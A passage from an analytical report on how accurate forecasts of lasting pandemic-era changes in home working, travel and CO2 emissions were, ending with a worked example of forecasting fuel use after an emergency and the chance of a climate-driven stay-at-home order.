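- *Keeping the model simple.* Complex statistical models had larger errors. Adding more variables, such as the course of the pandemic, brought no clear improvement.
- *Knowing the subject.* Teams did better if a member had published research on the measure in question.
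- *Having practised.* Teams with experience of earlier forecasting tournaments also did better.
- *Using fresh data.* Teams that entered both tournaments forecast the months from November to April twice. Their average score was 2.54 in May and 1.99 in November. Newcomers in November did just as well as teams revising an earlier forecast, so the new data seem to have mattered more than the revising.

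The teams' confidence had no relation to their accuracy. The useful habits had small effects, and together the teams' methods and backgrounds accounted for only about 4% of the differences in accuracy. Careful people may be more likely to use data, so part of the apparent benefit of using data may come from their care.

Igor Grossmann, the psychologist who founded the Collaborative, also worked on the study by Hutcherson and colleagues, so the two results are not fully independent. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the experts*, he recalls a researcher who told a conference that their theory had "predicted everything in the pandemic". He advises social scientists to avoid predictions without caveats and to consider base rates, or how often something has happened in similar cases.

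Neither study covered travel, spending or emissions. The best forecasts to score on these topics come from people who described their own plans and from energy analysts.

### What Americans expected to do themselves

Two studies from one American research project asked people how they would live once the virus was no longer a threat. *The potential stickiness of pandemic-induced behavior changes in the United States* (Salon, Conway and colleagues, 2021) used 7,613 responses from July to October 2020. *The Enduring Effects of COVID-19 on Travel Behavior in the United States* (Javadinasr, Magassy and colleagues, 2021) followed 2,973 people until May 2021.

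| Activity | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Working at home more than once a week | 26% of workers in the 2020 survey and 34% in the later one, up from 13% and 16% | 38% of full-time employees worked at home for at least part of the week in 2025–26 |
| Commuting | 17% fewer days | About a fifth fewer |
| Business flights | 41% of business flyers would fly less and 8% more | Companies' travel spending was 12% or 13% lower worldwide in 2025, after inflation |
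| Leisure flights | 24% would fly less and 17% more | Total air passengers were 9% above their 2019 level worldwide in 2025 |
| Eating in restaurants | Over 20% fewer people would go at least a few times a week | Sales passed their old level by mid-2021, before adjusting for inflation |
| Commuting by public transport | 31% fewer commuters, or nearly 40% fewer trips | Most American operators still had fewer passengers |

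The forecasts for work were good. People expected to commute 3.42 days a week after the pandemic, compared with 4.1 before it and 1.75 in 2020. That implies a retention rate of (4.1 − 3.42) ÷ (4.1 − 1.75), or 0.29, compared with an actual rate of 0.37 for American home working. The two rates are not quite comparable, because some people had stopped commuting in 2020 after losing their jobs. Even so, few experts in the tournaments came as close on any subject as these people did by describing their own plans. They knew their jobs, had tried working at home for months, and had some idea of what their employers would allow.

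The answers on flying are harder to score because they show how many people expected to change their flying, not by how much. If each of them changed it by a third, business trips would fall by 11% and leisure trips by about 2%. The business estimate is close to the actual fall in spending. Leisure trips rose instead, assuming that Americans' holiday flights followed the world total.

Forecasters could have used the reasons people gave to correct the forecast for leisure flights. Salon and colleagues found that two-thirds of those who expected fewer business trips had lasting reasons, mainly that video calls worked well. But nearly half of the expected reductions in personal flights came from worries about the pandemic that were likely to fade. Removing half of the 24% who planned fewer leisure flights would have left 12%, compared with 17% who planned more, so forecasters would have predicted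 a rise.

Another warning sign was that some of people's reasons for planning to fly less were already fading. Among people who planned fewer leisure flights, the share who disliked sharing a close space with strangers fell from 69% in 2020 to 53% in the later survey. Among those who planned fewer business flights, the share who expected smaller travel budgets fell from 47% to 27%, while the share who mentioned video meetings hardly changed, from 46% to 44%.

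Both kinds of reason applied to public transport. Salon and colleagues attributed about half of the expected fall in trips to less frequent commuting and another 40% to people switching to cars. Magassy and colleagues later found that most American operators were still struggling with low passenger numbers, so the forecasts were right that use would fall. Without a national figure for commuting trips, it is impossible to say whether either forecast fall, 31% or 40%, was close.

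General questions were much less useful than specific ones. More than 70% of people said there were aspects of pandemic life they would like to keep, but in the detailed results from Salon and colleagues, only 29% answered "yes". Another 45% answered "maybe", which does not indicate a plan.

### Forecasts of the fall in emissions

In May 2020, Le Quéré (2020) and the rest of the East Anglia team published three estimates of how far CO2 emissions would fall over the whole year. Each assumed a different path out of lockdown. The team also quoted a forecast from the International Energy Agency and made a simple check that used only economic data:

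change in emissions ≈ change in economic output + change in emissions per unit of output

The International Monetary Fund expected output to fall by 3%, and emissions per unit of output had been falling by 2.7% a year. Together, these give a 5.7% fall in emissions. The latest figure for the actual fall, in CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), is also 5.7%.

| Forecast made in spring 2020 | Predicted fall | Error |
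|---|---|---|
| Activity back to normal by mid-June | 4.2% | 1.5 points too small |
| Activity back to normal by the end of July | 5.3% | 0.4 points too small |
| As above, with mild restrictions until December | 7.5% | 1.8 points too large |
| Simple calculation from economic output | 5.7% | None |
| International Energy Agency | 8% | 2.3 points too large |

The team's range of 4% to 7% was therefore a good one, with the outcome close to its middle. But the uncertainty around the three estimates was much wider, from 2.2% to 13%, and the outcome was unlikely to fall outside that.

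The middle estimate was nearly right, though partly for the wrong reason. It assumed that restrictions would be over by August, but many countries still had them in December, and several had gone back into lockdown. The estimate that assumed restrictions all year was more realistic about this but had a larger error. One explanation is that the team measured the effect of restrictions in the spring, and equally strict rules reduced activity less in the autumn. The size of the error also depends on the baseline. If emissions would otherwise have grown by 1%, the pandemic lowered them by about 6.7%, and the error shrinks to 0.8 points.

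The team later put the fall at 7%, with a range of 3% to 11%, because some restrictions had persisted, according to *Supplemental data* from ICOS, a European greenhouse gas research network. The team had more information by then, but its new best estimate was further from the figure that researchers now accept.

The simple calculation was exactly right partly by luck. In June the International Monetary Fund revised its forecast for output to a fall of 4.9%, and the same calculation would then have given a 7.6% fall in emissions. The ranking also depends on which edition of the carbon budget is used. In the 2025 edition, emissions fell by 5.2% in 2020, which would make the team's middle estimate the most accurate of the five.

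Forecasts of the rebound were less accurate. Le Quéré and colleagues quoted forecasts that emissions would rise 5.8% worldwide and 3.5% in the United States in 2021. They actually rose about 4.9% and 6.5%.

Their most useful prediction was qualitative. They wrote that most of the changes were "likely to be temporary" because energy and transport systems had not changed. They had compared the pandemic with the financial crisis and the oil crises, which anyone could have done in May 2020.

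### Choosing what to forecast

Suppose a new emergency closes much of a country, and its use of petrol and diesel falls by 20% within weeks. A forecaster wants to know how much of that fall will last.

A forecaster using the episode first has to choose a date and a baseline. Global oil emissions after the pandemic show how much these choices matter. The rates below are calculated from yearly figures reproduced by Open Climate Data, with 2020 as the crisis period. Oil emissions grew by about 1.3% a year in the five years before the pandemic.

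| Year | Retention rate, flat baseline | Retention rate, baseline growing by 1.3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 2022 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 2023 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 2024 | −0.10 | 0.44 |

Anyone who took the 2021 rate as permanent would have been badly wrong with either baseline. Our forecaster therefore chooses the fourth year after the emergency. Road fuel use in her country had been steady for a decade, so she uses a flat baseline. She also writes down which statistics she will check the result against, since a later edition may differ.

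### Splitting the fall by cause

Next she divides the fall into parts that should end at different times. Of the 20 points, she attributes 12 to closed shops, schools and workplaces, 4 to people who can work from home, 2 to lost income and 2 to new equipment, such as electric vans that firms bought during the emergency. She has to count each trip only once, so if a waiter has lost his job because his restaurant is closed, the trips he no longer makes can go under closures or lost income, but not both.

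She then gives each part a retention rate. The first set of rates in the table is purely illustrative. In the second set, she replaces them with results from past crises where she could.

| Cause | Fall | Illustrative rate | Points left | Rate from evidence | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closures | 12 points | 5% | 0.6 | 0% | 0 |
| Home working | 4 points | 40% | 1.6 | 37% | 1.5 |
| Lost income | 2 points | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
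| New equipment | 2 points | 80% | 1.6 | 80% (a guess) | 1.6 |
| **Total** | **20 points** | | **3.8** | | **3.1** |

With the illustrative rates, 3.8 points of the fall remain, or 19%, compared with 3.1 points, or about 15%, with the better-supported rates. Most of what remains comes from home working and equipment, although they caused less than a third of the original fall.

The rate for closures comes from Australia, where by 2022–23 people in the states with long lockdowns were spending no less on restaurants and transport than people in the other states. The rate for home working is the American one, which counts days rather than litres of fuel. If extra trips on days at home use up a third of the fuel saved, the rate falls to about 25% and only one point remains. The zero for lost income is based on the financial crisis, after which emissions recovered within a year. Nobody seems to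 have measured a rate for vans and similar equipment, so the 80% is a judgement that most of it will still be in use.

The result is most sensitive to the rate for closures. Raising that rate by ten percentage points adds 1.2 points to the total, while the same change for home working adds only 0.4. A forecaster of fuel use should therefore spend more time on whether shops and schools will fill up again than on home offices, which people argued about a great deal in 2020.

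To get a range, she repeats the sum with a low and a high rate for each part:

- For closures she uses −15% and 15%, roughly the results for air travel in 2025 with different baselines.
- For home working she uses 25% and 50%.
- For lost income she uses 0% and 30%, in case some industries never reopen, as happened after the end of the Soviet Union.
- For equipment she uses 60% and 95%.

The part of the fall that remains ranges from 0.4 points (2%) if every rate is at its low end to 6.3 points (32%) if every rate is at its high end.

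### Checking against earlier crises

A calculation like this can look precise and still leave out something important, such as a change in the price of oil, so the forecaster should compare it with a reference class of past crises. Oil emissions are an imperfect proxy for road fuel because they also include planes, ships and factories, but the data go back far enough to cover four crises.

| Crisis | Fall in world oil emissions | Level four years after the low point, compared with before the crisis |
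|---|---|---|
| First oil crisis, 1973–75 | 2.6% | 12% higher |
| Second oil crisis, 1979–83 | 10.9% | 7% lower |
| Financial crisis, 2008–09 | 2.2% | 3% higher |
| Pandemic, 2019–20 | 11.3% | 1% higher |

Emissions were still below their old level only after the second oil crisis, when the retention rate was 0.64. The rates for the two small falls, −4.7 and −1.5, are useless as forecasts because dividing by a very small fall turns ordinary growth into a large negative number. Comparing levels is better in such cases.

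There are only four cases, and they differ in the price of oil, which was high for years after 1979 and low in 2020. If the new emergency makes fuel scarce, the forecaster should expect more of the fall to last. If it only keeps people at home, the pandemic is the closest match. The pandemic's rate in the fourth year was −0.10 with a flat baseline and 0.44 with a growing one, although electric cars that people would have bought anyway explain some of the 0.44.

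Her estimate of 15% lies between those two figures, so she has no strong reason to move it. But her range of 2% to 32% is too narrow, because it excludes both. She might widen it to between −10% and 45%. She would then forecast that fuel use in the fourth year will be about 3 points below the baseline, with a four in five chance of being between 2 points above and 9 points below. The "four in five" is a judgement, but others can use it to score her. If she makes many such forecasts, about a fifth of the outcomes should fall outside her ranges.

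### The chance that there will be an emergency

This forecast begins after the emergency has started, so it is a *conditional forecast*, one that describes what will happen if an event occurs without predicting whether it will. Hutcherson and colleagues suggest that psychologists may be better at conditional predictions, such as how a particular policy would change behaviour, than at predicting how society will change overall. Their study did not test this, but it is plausible because a conditional forecast does not have to predict whether the event will occur, which is a large source of error.

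The shutdown is good evidence for conditional forecasts about acute emergencies. It shows how far people cut their travel when a government orders them to stay at home and they are afraid, and how much of the cut remains afterwards. It is much weaker evidence about whether a government will ever treat a slow threat in the same way. To forecast the effect of such an emergency, one has to multiply:

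chance of an emergency and a large fall = chance of an emergency × chance of a large fall if there is one

Suppose a forecaster is asked whether climate change will lead a particular country to order most people to stay at home within the next ten years, and whether its fuel use will then fall by at least 15%. Before 2020, she might have given a fall of that size only a 40% chance, even with such an order. After seeing the shutdown, she raises this to 80%. The table shows how much difference that makes.

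| Chance of the order | Combined chance, using 40% | Combined chance, using 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |

If a forecaster thinks the order is very unlikely, what she learned from the shutdown changes her forecast by less than one percentage point. Someone who goes from "people stayed at home in 2020" to an 80% chance of a similar response to climate change is implicitly assuming that the order is certain.

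The forecaster needs separate evidence for the chance that a government will order people to stay at home to cut greenhouse gas emissions. No national government seems ever to have done so. With about 200 countries and 30 years of climate negotiations, that is some 6,000 country-years without a case. A statistical rule of thumb for events that have never happened puts the highest plausible rate at 3 divided by the number of trials, which here is 0.05% a year for each country, or 0.5% over ten years. The chance could be higher, because the rule assumes that countries decide independently, and governments plainly copied one another in March 2020. Climate damage is also growing, which could make such an order more likely. The forecaster could reasonably choose 2%, but she would struggle to defend 50%.

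She also has to define the event carefully. Britain's House of Commons declared a climate emergency in May 2019 without requiring anyone to stay at home. A heatwave or fuel shortage might lead to real restrictions, but she has to multiply the chances of each step. If the chance of a severe enough episode is 30%, the chance that the government responds with a stay-at-home order is 10%, and the chance of a large fall in fuel use after that is 80%, the combined chance is 2.4%. Even then, the government may lift the order when the episode passes, as Pakistan did with most of its fuel-saving rules in June 2026.

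Fuel use can also fall by 15% without any emergency, for example because people buy electric cars. If that has a 30% chance over ten years, and the order has a 2% chance, the total chance of a large fall is:

(0.02 × 0.8) + (0.98 × 0.3) = 0.016 + 0.294 = 0.31

Nearly all of the 31% comes from the years without an emergency. For a question like this, the price of electric cars is much more useful to study than the spring of 2020.
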